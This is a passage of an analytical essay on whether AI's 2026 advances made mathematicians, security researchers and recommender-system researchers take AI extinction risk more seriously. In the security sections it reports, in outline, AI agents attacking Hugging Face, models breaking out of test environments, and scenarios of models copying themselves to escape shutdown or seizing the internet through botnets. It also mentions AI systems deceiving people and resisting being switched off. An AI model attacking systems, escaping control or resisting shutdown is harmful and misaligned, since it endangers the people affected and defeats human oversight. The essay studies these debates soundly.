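The 2023 round also invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. This probably made little difference, because the 58% of respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the full sample. The field's growth is a harder problem. Each round sampled recent authors rather than following the same people, so the median could have stayed at 5% while established researchers became more worried and less worried newcomers joined them. This probably didn't happen on a large scale, since senior and junior researchers gave similar estimates in 2023.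 But a flat median still doesn't show that few people changed their minds.

### When people argue for months

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, followed the same people while they argued. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which participants forecast existential risks and tried to persuade each other. Some were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and others were experts on particular risks. Grace and colleagues give these median forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

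| Participants | Number | Median forecast |
|---|---:|---:|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | Part of 59 | 2% |
| AI experts | Part of 59 | 3% |
| General existential risk experts | 15 | 4.75% |

The AI experts' median estimate was about eight times that of the superforecasters. Long debate changed participants' views little, and a follow-up project had much the same result, even though sceptics and people worried about AI examined their disagreement in more depth. The participants probably disagreed about more basic matters, such as how much weight to give an argument about something that has never happened. Lack of time or of a chance to hear the other side can't be the main reason they still disagreed.

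That seems hard to reconcile with Gates's interviews, where less than an hour of conversation had a lasting effect on half of those who replied. The difference may be partly due to measurement. A researcher whose estimate rose from 1% to 2% could truthfully report a lasting effect, but that change would hardly narrow the gap between a sceptic and someone who expects a catastrophe. The participants also differed. Most of Gates's researchers had never heard of AI alignment, and there was weak evidence that people new to the subject were more likely to report lasting effects. A first conversation with someone new to the argument may therefore achieve more than another month of debate with someone who has already considered and rejected it.

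## Why did mathematicians take up the issue in 2026?

Mathematics is a good test of Critch's forecast that people will listen more as AI becomes more frightening. In 2026 AI systems solved some of the subject's most famous problems, and mathematicians could check the work themselves rather than rely on companies' descriptions. That September, 42 eminent mathematicians wrote a letter about AI's danger to humanity. Five days earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had published a declaration about AI's danger to mathematics. The declaration attracted far more signatures than the letter.

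### From scepticism to alarm

As late as June, many mathematicians were more worried about hype. The Leiden Declaration, which grew out of a workshop the previous September, described five risks that AI posed to their subject. It had more than 1,500 signatures, according to Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*. The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) quotes the declaration's claim that AI developers have "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do. The declaration also criticizes publicity that treats particular mathematical tasks as a measure of general reasoning.

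By then an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. He conjectured in 1946 that drawing dots in a regular grid gives the most pairs exactly the same distance apart, but in May the model found less symmetric patterns with many more such pairs. On 1 August OpenAI announced results on ten more problems, three of them also from Erdős, as Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) recounts.

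Howlett reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics in early September. This was probably the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for how fluids move. Mathematicians had worked on it for about 90 years, and it is one of the seven Millennium Problems, each with a prize of $1 million. By late November, *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) had added the Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed, to the list of problems solved with substantial help from AI.

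| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI model disproves Erdős's conjecture |
| June | Mathematicians release the Leiden Declaration |
| Summer | Jacob Tsimerman wins a Fields Medal and announces a move to AI safety |
| 1 August | OpenAI announces ten more results |
| Early September | AI solves one of the biggest open problems |
| 11 September | 25 Fields medallists publish their declaration |
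| 16 September | 42 mathematicians write to the Royal Society |
| 29 October | The Royal Society holds a conference on AI and mathematics |
| November | The Riemann hypothesis joins the list of solved problems |

For some people, these results met a test that sceptics had set long before. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago, he and his colleagues would have said that an AI takeover would come with plenty of warning. They would have said that the time to panic was when AI agents escaped containment and hacked websites, and AI solved Millennium Problems. Aaronson thinks these things have now happened and has little patience for people who respond by inventing a new test.

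Sceptics deserve criticism if they keep moving the test, but the old test was only a rough proxy for risk. Solving Navier–Stokes shows that a system is very capable, which makes it more dangerous if it has bad goals or bad users, but doesn't show that it has either. AI researchers seem to have made this distinction after ChatGPT's release, when they predicted powerful AI much sooner but didn't raise their estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome.

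### The letter to the Royal Society

The 42 mathematicians who wrote on 16 September were all Fellows or Foreign Members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, the society's president, expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and its implications for humanity and civilisation. They wanted the society to declare publicly that the situation was an emergency, and to use its authority to convince the government and the media. They did not propose a moratorium or any particular regulation, according to Коваленко (2026), in *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of the press coverage.

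In three months, the mathematicians had seen the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic go from roughly the level of a strong student to solving several open research questions. They thought the models might well surpass human mathematicians fairly soon. They argued that if progress could be this fast in mathematics, it could also be fast in cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, biological and chemical agents, and disinformation, so nobody should dismiss warnings about those dangers as exaggerated. They also argued that by the time the consequences were obvious to everyone, it would be too late to respond.

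The step from mathematics to other fields is the weakest part of this argument, and it resembles the inference that the Leiden Declaration had criticised in June. Mathematics is unusually convenient for training AI because a computer can check a proof, whereas there is no comparable way to check a plan for a new pathogen without making the pathogen. But the signatories needed only a modest version of the claim. They had seen a forecast that sounded like marketing come true in the one subject they could judge, which is a decent reason to take the next forecast more seriously.

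The signatories also stressed their independence, writing, "None of us have any significant involvement with AI companies." Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians and a corresponding Fellow of the society, supported the letter, but they excluded him because he had collaborated with the industry. Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician, introduced the letter on Tao's blog. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) noted that people often ask whether warnings about AI are just companies' hype. He replied that mathematicians, perhaps more than other scientists, "can see independently" that the speed of development is very worrying.

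The involvement of the 42 mathematicians is a partial answer to critics, such as the science writer Philip Ball, who think that extinction warnings serve the AI industry. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the industry. The mathematicians had no obvious financial reason to repeat such a story, and they could judge for themselves how good the models were at mathematics. They had no similar advantage in judging whether a very capable AI system would escape human control. On the wider danger, they pointed partly to warnings from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who all run AI companies.

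Almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). Two months later, Luckhurst (2026) reported in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* that 500 mathematicians had endorsed the letter after the original 42.

### What the conference discussed

On 29 October the Royal Society held a conference called "Mathematics in the age of AI", organised by Green and his Oxford colleague Jon Keating. About 300 people filled the room and at least 700 more watched online. The signatories had asked the society to declare an emergency, and Luckhurst doubted that a conference was the response they had in mind.

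Green opened the day by saying that mathematics might have a golden age ahead, "but much of what we value is under threat", according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*. The society's description of the event, reproduced in Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), lists mathematical discovery, checking proofs, human understanding, publishing, recognition, research culture and early-career researchers. It does not mention extinction. Speakers may have raised it anyway, but the organisers clearly built the day around the profession. Green's part in both the letter and the conference shows that someone can be very worried about humanity and still give time to the profession's own problems.

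A week earlier, 32 mathematicians had met at Harvard to discuss research in the age of AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) makes seven main recommendations, on topics such as hiring, training and shared libraries of formal proofs. AI safety appears in one clause of the sixth, as one of three purposes for partnerships between universities, industry and government.

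Mathematicians usually used the word "existential" for something other than human extinction. In *The End of Mathematics?*, a public lecture in London, Goriely (2026) considered an "existential crisis" that might end mathematics as we know it. A search for the word would therefore count a lot of worry about the future of mathematics as worry about extinction.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

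Tao, one of the 25 original signatories of the declaration of 11 September, published its text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists used "misalignment" to mean that AI companies and mathematicians have different goals, rather than in the AI safety sense of AI systems having the wrong goals. Companies want to solve famous problems to show how good their models are, whereas mathematicians want to understand why things are true, and a famous problem is mostly useful as a way of getting there.

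The medallists feared that mass-produced answers "could destroy fertile ground". A mathematician who solves a hard problem normally gives talks, answers questions and simplifies the argument until students can learn it. Supervisors choose problems partly for what students will learn by attempting them. If companies rush to announce solutions, the medallists argued, nobody has time to extract the new ideas or credit earlier work, and the problems are no longer useful for training.

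Other mathematicians had similar complaints. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* protested against an event at the California Institute of Technology where participants would prompt AI models to solve open problems, using $2 million of credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. It argued that AI-generated results harm the careers of people about to prove the same thing, and that mathematicians then have to check the results without pay.

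The medallists said that all of humanity might face similar issues, but they meant the risk of losing sight of what work is for, not the risk of everyone dying. A declaration about mathematics doesn't have to cover every danger, though, and Tao supported the Royal Society letter only five days later. Marcus (2026) recalls in *Two dire warnings* that in autumn 2024 Tao had been fairly optimistic about humans and machines working together.

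Mathematicians also disagreed with the declaration, mostly about mathematics. *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) presented two critics. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works at Google DeepMind, argued that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. He thought they should be curious about what AI makes possible rather than nostalgic. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, agreed that mathematics is about understanding but asked why anyone had expected companies to share that aim. He also found it odd to blame machines for being good at producing results, since universities had spent decades rewarding mathematicians for publishing as many as possible.

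Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, did not sign the letter either. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed that mathematics was in crisis but objected to the suggestion that solving problems is merely a tool for understanding. Some mathematicians, including him, value understanding as a tool for solving problems. We can't infer from any of these three objections whether the critic fears extinction. Nguyen, for example, could welcome AI-generated proofs and still worry about AI-designed weapons.

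### Comparing the signatures

The declaration had more than 7,200 signatures after five days, while the letter had about 500 endorsements after two months, a ratio of roughly 14 to one. This ratio is not a precise measure of how much mathematicians care about their profession relative to human survival.

The two texts reached different audiences. The declaration had its own website, 25 famous names from many countries, a version in *Le Monde* and coverage in *The Economist*. The letter was a Google document addressed to the president of a British academy. Its endorsement page, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026), appeared only after the declaration had collected thousands of names. Mathematicians outside Britain might have shared the letter's concerns but seen no reason to write to a British academy.

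If only a tenth as many people saw the letter as saw the declaration, and readers were equally willing to sign both, the letter would have collected about 720 endorsements, not very far above the actual number. The one-tenth figure is invented but not absurd, and it would explain most of the gap without any difference in what mathematicians care about.

The letter doesn't reliably measure concern about extinction either. Green's headline calls it a letter on existential risk, but its signatories wrote more broadly about humanity and civilisation. Someone who feared autonomous weapons or disinformation could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely. The declaration could also include signatories who are convinced that AI will kill everyone but who signed as colleagues concerned about more immediate problems.

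So the counts are weak evidence of what individual mathematicians fear most. The agendas at the Royal Society and Harvard are somewhat better evidence of what mathematicians do when they meet to decide on a response, and those agendas put concerns about the profession first. This may be because people tend to act on the part of a problem they understand and can do something about.

### Tim Gowers changes his mind about thinking about it

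Gowers helps test Critch's forecast because he described his views twice, nearly two years apart. In November 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, said online that he wanted a long recorded conversation with a well-known scientist. Somebody suggested Gowers, and he and Yudkowsky talked for three hours in January 2025.

The conversation did not persuade Gowers, and it was never released. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Gowers guesses that it went unreleased because he took the risk much less seriously than Yudkowsky did and offered little beyond the first objections that occur to most people. There were also problems with the sound. His main objection then was that an AI system would have to have wants before it could want to kill anybody. He continued to worry more about climate change.

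In early September 2026, Tsimerman asked Gowers to join the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which Tsimerman was setting up. Gowers accepted, although he was not an expert and was less concerned than Tsimerman. He did not know how worried he should be, and with stakes this high he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. He also decided that he should think harder about it himself when he joined the panel.

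Gowers began a blog post but got busy, and meanwhile extinction became a hot topic. He also learned some disturbing details of an incident he had been "too lazy" to read about before, involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then Jessica Wang, another mathematician who had turned towards AI safety, sat next to him at a conference dinner and gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He read it within 24 hours and thought it was better than he had expected. By 16 October he wanted to nudge others towards taking the problem seriously, though he remained far too uncertain to argue for a particular estimate of the danger.

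Gowers says he stayed away from the subject for so long because part of him actively resisted thinking about it. He asks whether he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years. He compares his resistance to avoiding Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* because people had told him that nobody could read it and go on eating meat.

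This complicates Critch's view. A frightening technology gives people a reason to pay attention, but also a reason to look away, because believing the argument about its dangers would oblige them to act. Surveys are unlikely to detect this, since few people will report that they avoided a question for fear of disliking the answer. This avoidance might also explain some of the polite agreement without action that Hobbhahn found.

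Several things could explain why a day with the book in 2026 did more to persuade Gowers than its author had in a three-hour recorded debate. AI had improved enormously in between. It may also have been easier for him to change his mind while reading alone than in a public debate, where he had a position to defend. He had also already joined Tsimerman's panel, which gave him a practical reason to learn the arguments. He took on that small piece of work before he had decided that the risk was large, though one might expect the opposite order.

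### Jacob Tsimerman was worried before the breakthroughs

Tsimerman went much further, announcing immediately after he received his Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 that he would give up mathematical research and turn to AI safety. If success means that researchers change their work, he is the clearest case, and he has the kind of mathematical ability that Wentworth wanted the field to recruit.

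Tsimerman gave two reasons, according to Gowers. He was very worried about the dangers of AI, particularly extinction, and he did not see much future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing. The first worry predated the results of 2026. In 2025 he and Critch wrote a paper that tries to classify the ways AI might kill everyone, with example scenarios for each class. They wrote it at least several months before the Erdős result, and before the Leiden Declaration's complaints about hype.

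Tsimerman's concern may still have come partly from earlier progress in AI, which was already visible in 2025. Outreach may also have played a part, since Critch, who had urged his colleagues to engage outside researchers, was working with one who later changed careers. It isn't clear who approached whom, or whether Tsimerman was already convinced by then, in which case Critch gained a collaborator but didn't change his mind.

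The second reason depends much more on recent events. Before AI could do research mathematics, a mathematician who feared extinction had to give up a satisfying career to work on preventing it. By 2026 Tsimerman expected much of that career to disappear anyway. The academics Hobbhahn described agreed that AI was dangerous but kept working in their own fields because they needed to publish there. AI that does their research could remove that obstacle even if it doesn't make them any more afraid.

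Tsimerman thinks as many people as possible should work on the problem, though he admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more, especially in the short term, than a better mathematical theory of AI safety. Gowers adds that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. The arithmetic is right for a world of more than eight billion people, but nobody knows whether a group of mathematicians can lower the chance by 0.1%, by a thousandth of that, or at all.

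### Progress, contact and careers

The main evidence that visible progress led mathematicians to take up the issue is the Royal Society letter. Its signatories said they wrote because the models were improving rapidly at mathematics, and they wrote within about two weeks of the September breakthrough. In June, the best-known public statement by mathematicians had complained about exaggeration. People can be wrong about their own motives, but the timing is consistent with the signatories' explanation.

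Mathematicians may have been reacting to the same news as everyone else. AI executives had been warning of a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, and the subject was widely covered. A survey comparing mathematicians with scholars in a field where AI had made much less impressive progress would help test this. If concern had grown more among mathematicians, AI's progress in mathematics would be the likely reason, whereas an equal change in both groups would point to the news.

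The influence of personal contact is easier to see in Gowers's case. A colleague's invitation led him to start reading, and another mathematician gave him the book. Both were in his own field, which may matter, since his earlier conversation with an outsider had no effect. Contact also helped produce the statement about mathematics, which grew out of a week of discussions among the Fields medallists. Personal contact seems to spread whichever worry people already have.

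The threat to careers is the hardest influence to separate from the rest, because the same results made AI look dangerous and mathematicians' work look less secure. This threat affected Gowers as well as Tsimerman. Gowers's group in Cambridge had been trying to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how humans prove them. Gowers wrote that one of the group's main motivations disappeared once large language models could prove such theorems without that knowledge. He still considers the work worthwhile and has not announced a change of career.

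Most mathematicians are in a weaker position than a Fields medallist, who can leave research, found an institute and expect people to answer his emails. A doctoral student who loses faith in mathematics needs a salary and may not find a job in AI safety. If funders create jobs, some applicants will want above all to keep doing mathematics and may relabel their existing work as AI safety. Gowers's account names two mathematicians who have turned to AI safety, Tsimerman and Wang. There are probably others, but even ten would be about 2% of the number who have endorsed the Royal Society letter.

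## Did security and recommender-system researchers become more receptive?

Critch predicted that people would listen more as AI became more frightening. He had cybersecurity and recommender systems in mind, so those fields test his prediction more directly than mathematics does. AI became far better at hacking in 2026, and many security specialists publicly gave their views on this. There is much less evidence on recommender systems.

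### AI's hacking ability in 2026

In March, before the year's most famous model appeared, security leaders Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos warned that AI was finding software flaws faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). They also thought that most organisations were unprepared.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The company gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems first. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete an AISI simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The advance was not limited to one company, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks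 among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks.

Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. In the best-known case, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that such a model can find unknown flaws and exploit them in several well-protected systems without a person directing each step.

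On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a much harder simulated network in every completed run. The network had stronger security controls, and its designers had not planted a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could do to a well-run company. Still, models had gone from breaking into a weakly defended network to breaking into a hardened one in less than eight months.

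### In spring, people argued about Mythos

Many of the people most alarmed by Mythos were not security researchers. Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* mostly quotes people from industry, investment and AI. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, asked readers to imagine a horde of AI agents cataloguing every weakness in their technology. Lucas Nelson, a partner at a cybersecurity investment firm, said that AI was finding flaws at an accelerating rate while people still fixed them at human speed. Both may be right, but both also benefit financially when companies spend more on security.

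Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* collected doubts about Mythos from people in the field. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, said, "You don't need Mythos to find the vulnerabilities they found." Stanislav Fort, an AI security expert, reported that eight cheap models had all identified a flaw that Anthropic had presented as evidence of Mythos's power.

A reader of Newport's article pointed out that Fort's company had shown the small models the faulty code, often with hints, whereas Mythos had to find it in a whole program. The company said in its report that its results were an upper bound on what those models could do alone. This is a serious objection, because searching is a large part of the work. Newport also noted that Mythos scored 83.1% on a security benchmark, compared with 66.6% for an earlier Anthropic model, and called this solid incremental progress. That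 was a defensible reading of one benchmark in April, but the progress from April to December is hard to call incremental.

Other practitioners accepted that Mythos was an advance but thought governments were overreacting. By early May, officials in several countries had met banks to discuss the model, and the White House was considering rules for new releases. In a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management, Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, complained of a "really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". He agreed that the technical advance was real, but thought the response went beyond what anyone knew about the model's effects in practice. A researcher with early access to the model said people could already find more flaws than they could handle, and that the hard part was checking and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser,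 a former FBI cybersecurity official, said most threats still didn't involve AI.

Extinction played little part in this argument. Goldstein connected Mythos to a wider "crisis of control", in which AI systems deceive people and resist being switched off, but the practitioners in the Reuters report talked about repairs, false alarms and ransomware. Someone's belief that the White House overreacted to a hacking tool doesn't show whether they think AI could end humanity.

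### In September, they argued about catastrophe

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down. He warned that within six to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported a slowdown.

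Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the scenario "a thought experiment masquerading as an evidence-based warning", according to Brenner (2026) in *AI Security Risks*. The internet runs on an enormous variety of equipment and software, and the warning didn't explain how one swarm could take and keep control of it all. Defenders have also spent three decades learning to separate networks, watch for intruders and break up botnets. Martin thought the scenario effectively assumed that all these defences would be absent or fail.

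This objection concerns what happens when defenders notice an attack and respond across millions of networks. AISI showed in December that a model could break into one hardened network, but nobody was defending it, so the result doesn't settle the objection. The security specialists seem to have the better argument on the narrow question of whether a swarm could seize the whole internet within a year.

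Some security specialists rejected the idea that AI models could escape human control. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had warned that humanity might not survive five years, said that people couldn't unplug a deployed model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, who once worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that there was "zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models escaping this way, because they need machines found almost only in data centres. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Tait's reply and similar comments from other specialists.

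Tait is right that a frontier model can't run on somebody's laptop, but "zero" is too strong. A system that is very good at breaking into networks might break into one of the many data centres. Smaller models are also catching up. In 2025 AISI found that models anyone can download were six to ten months behind the leaders at hacking tasks, and the gap had since narrowed. AISI did not know whether those models would match the latest jump.

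Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who leads threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, took the summer's hacks seriously and wanted businesses to strengthen their systems and policymakers to discuss solutions. But he was worried about "cybersecurity being used essentially as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". He thought people were jumping from AI that can hack everything to AI that controls everything, and then to AI that kills everyone.

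Critch had expected outsiders to make something like that jump. Guerrero-Saade could imagine a devastating cyberattack, but he objected to each further step. His objection has some force, because hacking a power company's network doesn't by itself kill everyone who depends on it. But he was answering an argument that relied on hacking alone. Many people who fear extinction expect an AI system to use several kinds of power, some of which it might get without hacking.

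Amodei's warning may even have made security specialists less receptive. Brenner argued that when an industry leader exaggerates, opponents get an easy reason to dismiss the larger warning. Security specialists call this kind of claim FUD (fear, uncertainty and doubt) and have complained for years about salespeople who use it. Being vague about a botnet scenario is especially damaging with this audience. It is unknown whether the warning changed anyone's view of extinction.

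### An invitation from the other side

Rob T. Lee, a security practitioner, was more open to the subject. In *Secure What Is Already Here* (Lee, 2026), he wrote that predicting whether humanity will exist in five years isn't cybersecurity's job. But he thought the risk was above zero and that doom scenarios deserve the same investigation as any other incident.

Lee objected that security specialists were being left out. On 16 September three AI risk researchers briefed US senators on the dangers of AI, and none of them had made a career in cybersecurity, forensics or incident response. Lee argued that when a model breaks out of a test environment, people trained to examine evidence should establish what happened. He thought companies' tests of their most advanced models still made too little use of such people, though he said he would accept correction from anyone who runs those tests. Lee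 was asking for his own field to be included, whereas outreach is usually pictured as AI safety researchers trying to interest a reluctant field.

Lee also investigated the botnet scenario himself by looking at what it would cost. In 2016, a botnet of hijacked cameras and video recorders made Twitter, Reddit and Netflix unreachable for most of a day, and those devices cost the attacker nothing. A botnet of AI agents, however, needs expensive computing power. Nobody has published the cost of the attack on Hugging Face, so Lee used the cost of dealing with it. Two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent about $400,000 on AI usage over six days to work out what the agents had done. OpenAI put its own clean-up at three million hours of chip time, worth between $4 million and $15 million.

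These figures are a weak guide to what an attack would cost, since reconstructing an attack is different from carrying one out. The agents also ran on OpenAI's own computers, so cost did not stop the attack, and price would matter little to a swarm that stole its computing power. Even so, the cost of running a swarm limits how large and persistent it could be, which people who worry about takeover scenarios need to know. Lee addressed this question while declining to forecast whether humanity will survive.

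### How far did the security community move?

By late 2026 concern about cyberattacks was high, at least among officials. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI capable of overwhelming government and business defences was months away (Regan, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*, 2026). In November NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on critical British infrastructure within two years. After the December test, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that AI's progress had changed the risks they face.

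People disagreed even about cyberattacks. In September, officials and executives told Geller (2026, *Don't let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn*) that simple attacks still did far more damage than anything involving AI. Two weeks later, Martin (2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

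The closest thing to a wider warning came from an intelligence chief. On 5 December, Associated Press' *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026) reported that she had spoken of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI and urged developers to open their laboratories to testing. But she isn't a researcher, and a catastrophe need not be existential. In late September, Associated Press' *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) had described the idea of AI pursuing its own agenda as increasingly plausible to researchers and experts. That is some evidence of greater receptiveness, but "researchers and experts" is a broad group, and the security specialists who answered Amodei that month were mostly becoming less receptive.

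Conference programmes give a rough idea of what a field considers its business. Aspen Digital's *2026 Aspen Cyber Summit* (2026) lists 15 sessions for the summit on 17 November, on subjects such as energy, trade, local defences and the security of AI infrastructure. No session title mentions extinction or loss of control over AI. This was a single policy conference, and speakers can raise subjects that aren't in the title. The programme resembles the Royal Society's programme for mathematicians, which also concentrated on the profession's own problems.

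There seems to be no survey of security researchers' views on extinction, let alone a repeated one. The closest is a survey of national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology and the Future of Life Institute, which Verman and Karlen (2026), in *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security*, call the first of its kind. As a first survey, it has no earlier round to compare with, and it covers people who make national security decisions rather than people who study software flaws.

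The security community did fairly well by the weakest standard of receptivity, since its members read the warnings and answered them in detail. Nobody measured their willingness to do this in 2022, so it's impossible to say whether it has increased.

There is little sign that security and recommender-system researchers agree that existential risk from AI matters. Most of the named specialists who addressed the subject rejected the scenarios put to them, and Lee, the most sympathetic, thought forecasting human survival was not his field's job. But journalists picked these people, sometimes for articles about scepticism. Johnson describes a "growing chorus" of such professionals without counting them. Some security researchers who fear extinction may also have taken jobs at AI companies and stopped giving interviews.

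Many people changed their work. Software makers sped up repairs, organisations with access to Mythos searched their own systems for flaws, and Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities includes experienced hackers. Some of this probably reduces existential risk, because better-defended networks make it harder for an AI system to take over. But ordinary cyberattacks are reason enough for nearly all of it, so it's poor evidence that anyone changed their work out of concern about extinction.

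In April people disputed whether Mythos was much better at hacking than earlier models. By September critics like Guerrero-Saade took the hacks seriously and instead disputed whether they made a larger catastrophe likely. Specialists may have come to accept how capable the systems were, although different people spoke each time and some, like Mandia, had been alarmed since March.

Critch was right that powerful AI would make a security disaster easy to imagine. He also expected security researchers to go on to imagine an existential one, but most didn't do so publicly. One reason may be that they could already act on their alarm by asking for better defences. They also know many ways attacks fail. Mathematicians, by contrast, had reasoned from AI's progress in mathematics to dangers in subjects they knew less well, where objections come less easily to mind.

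### Recommender systems and the word "alignment"

Some people concerned about AI had taken an interest in recommender systems well before Critch's comment. In 2019 Vendrov and Nixon posted *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* on the effective altruists' forum, proposing to make these systems a cause area, a problem to which the movement directs money and careers. They complained that the Facebook news feed, YouTube's homepage, Netflix and Twitter were optimized for clicks and time spent because those are easy to measure and improve. Alignment researchers worry about a similar problem, in which a system optimizes a measurable stand-in for what people want, but recommender systems already affected a large part of the world.

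Readers disagreed about whether this was a good use of effort. One commenter was unconvinced that recommender systems caused a major problem. Without a clear problem to fix, the commenter argued, a change might easily do harm, and the main case for the proposal seemed to be that it would also help align much more powerful AI. A supporter who had talked to many people in social science, healthcare, education, the media and AI safety reported that, after about half an hour, essentially all of them said they had overlooked the importance of aligning recommender systems.

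The high rate of agreement probably means very little, because it is easy to tell an enthusiast that you had overlooked his subject. These people were also agreeing about recommender systems, and many may have done so because they were worried about misinformation or teenagers' mental health, without thinking about extinction.

A community did form around the subject. Its members studied how companies had changed real recommenders to serve values such as diversity, fairness, well-being and factual accuracy. Companies usually had people label examples, trained a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) on the labels, and used it to promote or demote posts. This worked for a variety of problems, but companies dealt with them one at a time and rarely involved users. The researchers therefore looked to AI alignment for ways to learn more complicated values directly from the people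 affected, such as asking for their judgement after giving them time to discuss a question.

So recommender-system researchers took ideas from alignment, which is the reverse of what Critch most needed. They listed open problems that include designing controls people will use, measuring a recommender's long-term effects, and getting universities and companies to collaborate. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* describes a workshop with similar interests, where promising ideas included surveying users, paying them for better data and letting them choose between competing feeds. Participants also contributed to the first bibliography of research on recommender alignment.

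None of this work is about existential risk. The researchers borrowed the word "alignment" and some methods for their own problems, so someone who searched for papers containing that word could wrongly conclude that the field had joined AI safety. I don't think this counts as relabelling in the bad sense, since the researchers did new work and mostly didn't claim to be preventing extinction.

Recommender-system research might still be useful for existential safety. A recommender has to serve millions of people who want different things, and Critch rated computational social choice highly because he expected society to face the same problem with much more powerful AI. Recommenders are one of the few places where researchers can test solutions on a large scale. This is a reason to read the field's papers whether or not anyone in the field fears extinction.

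### How receptive are recommender researchers?

Critch associated social media with the danger of propaganda. A recommender could spread it by choosing what people see, for instance by showing someone a thousand posts on one side of a question. A researcher could take this very seriously as a threat to elections without seeing how it could lead to extinction.

Recommender-system researchers have listened to alignment researchers and used their methods, but almost nothing is known about whether they agree that existential risk matters. There seems to be no survey of their views on extinction, and no open letter from them like the mathematicians'. Much of their work on human values predates ChatGPT, so the more alarming systems that followed can't have caused that work.

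## What do biology, nanotechnology and cryonics show about persuading a neighbouring field?

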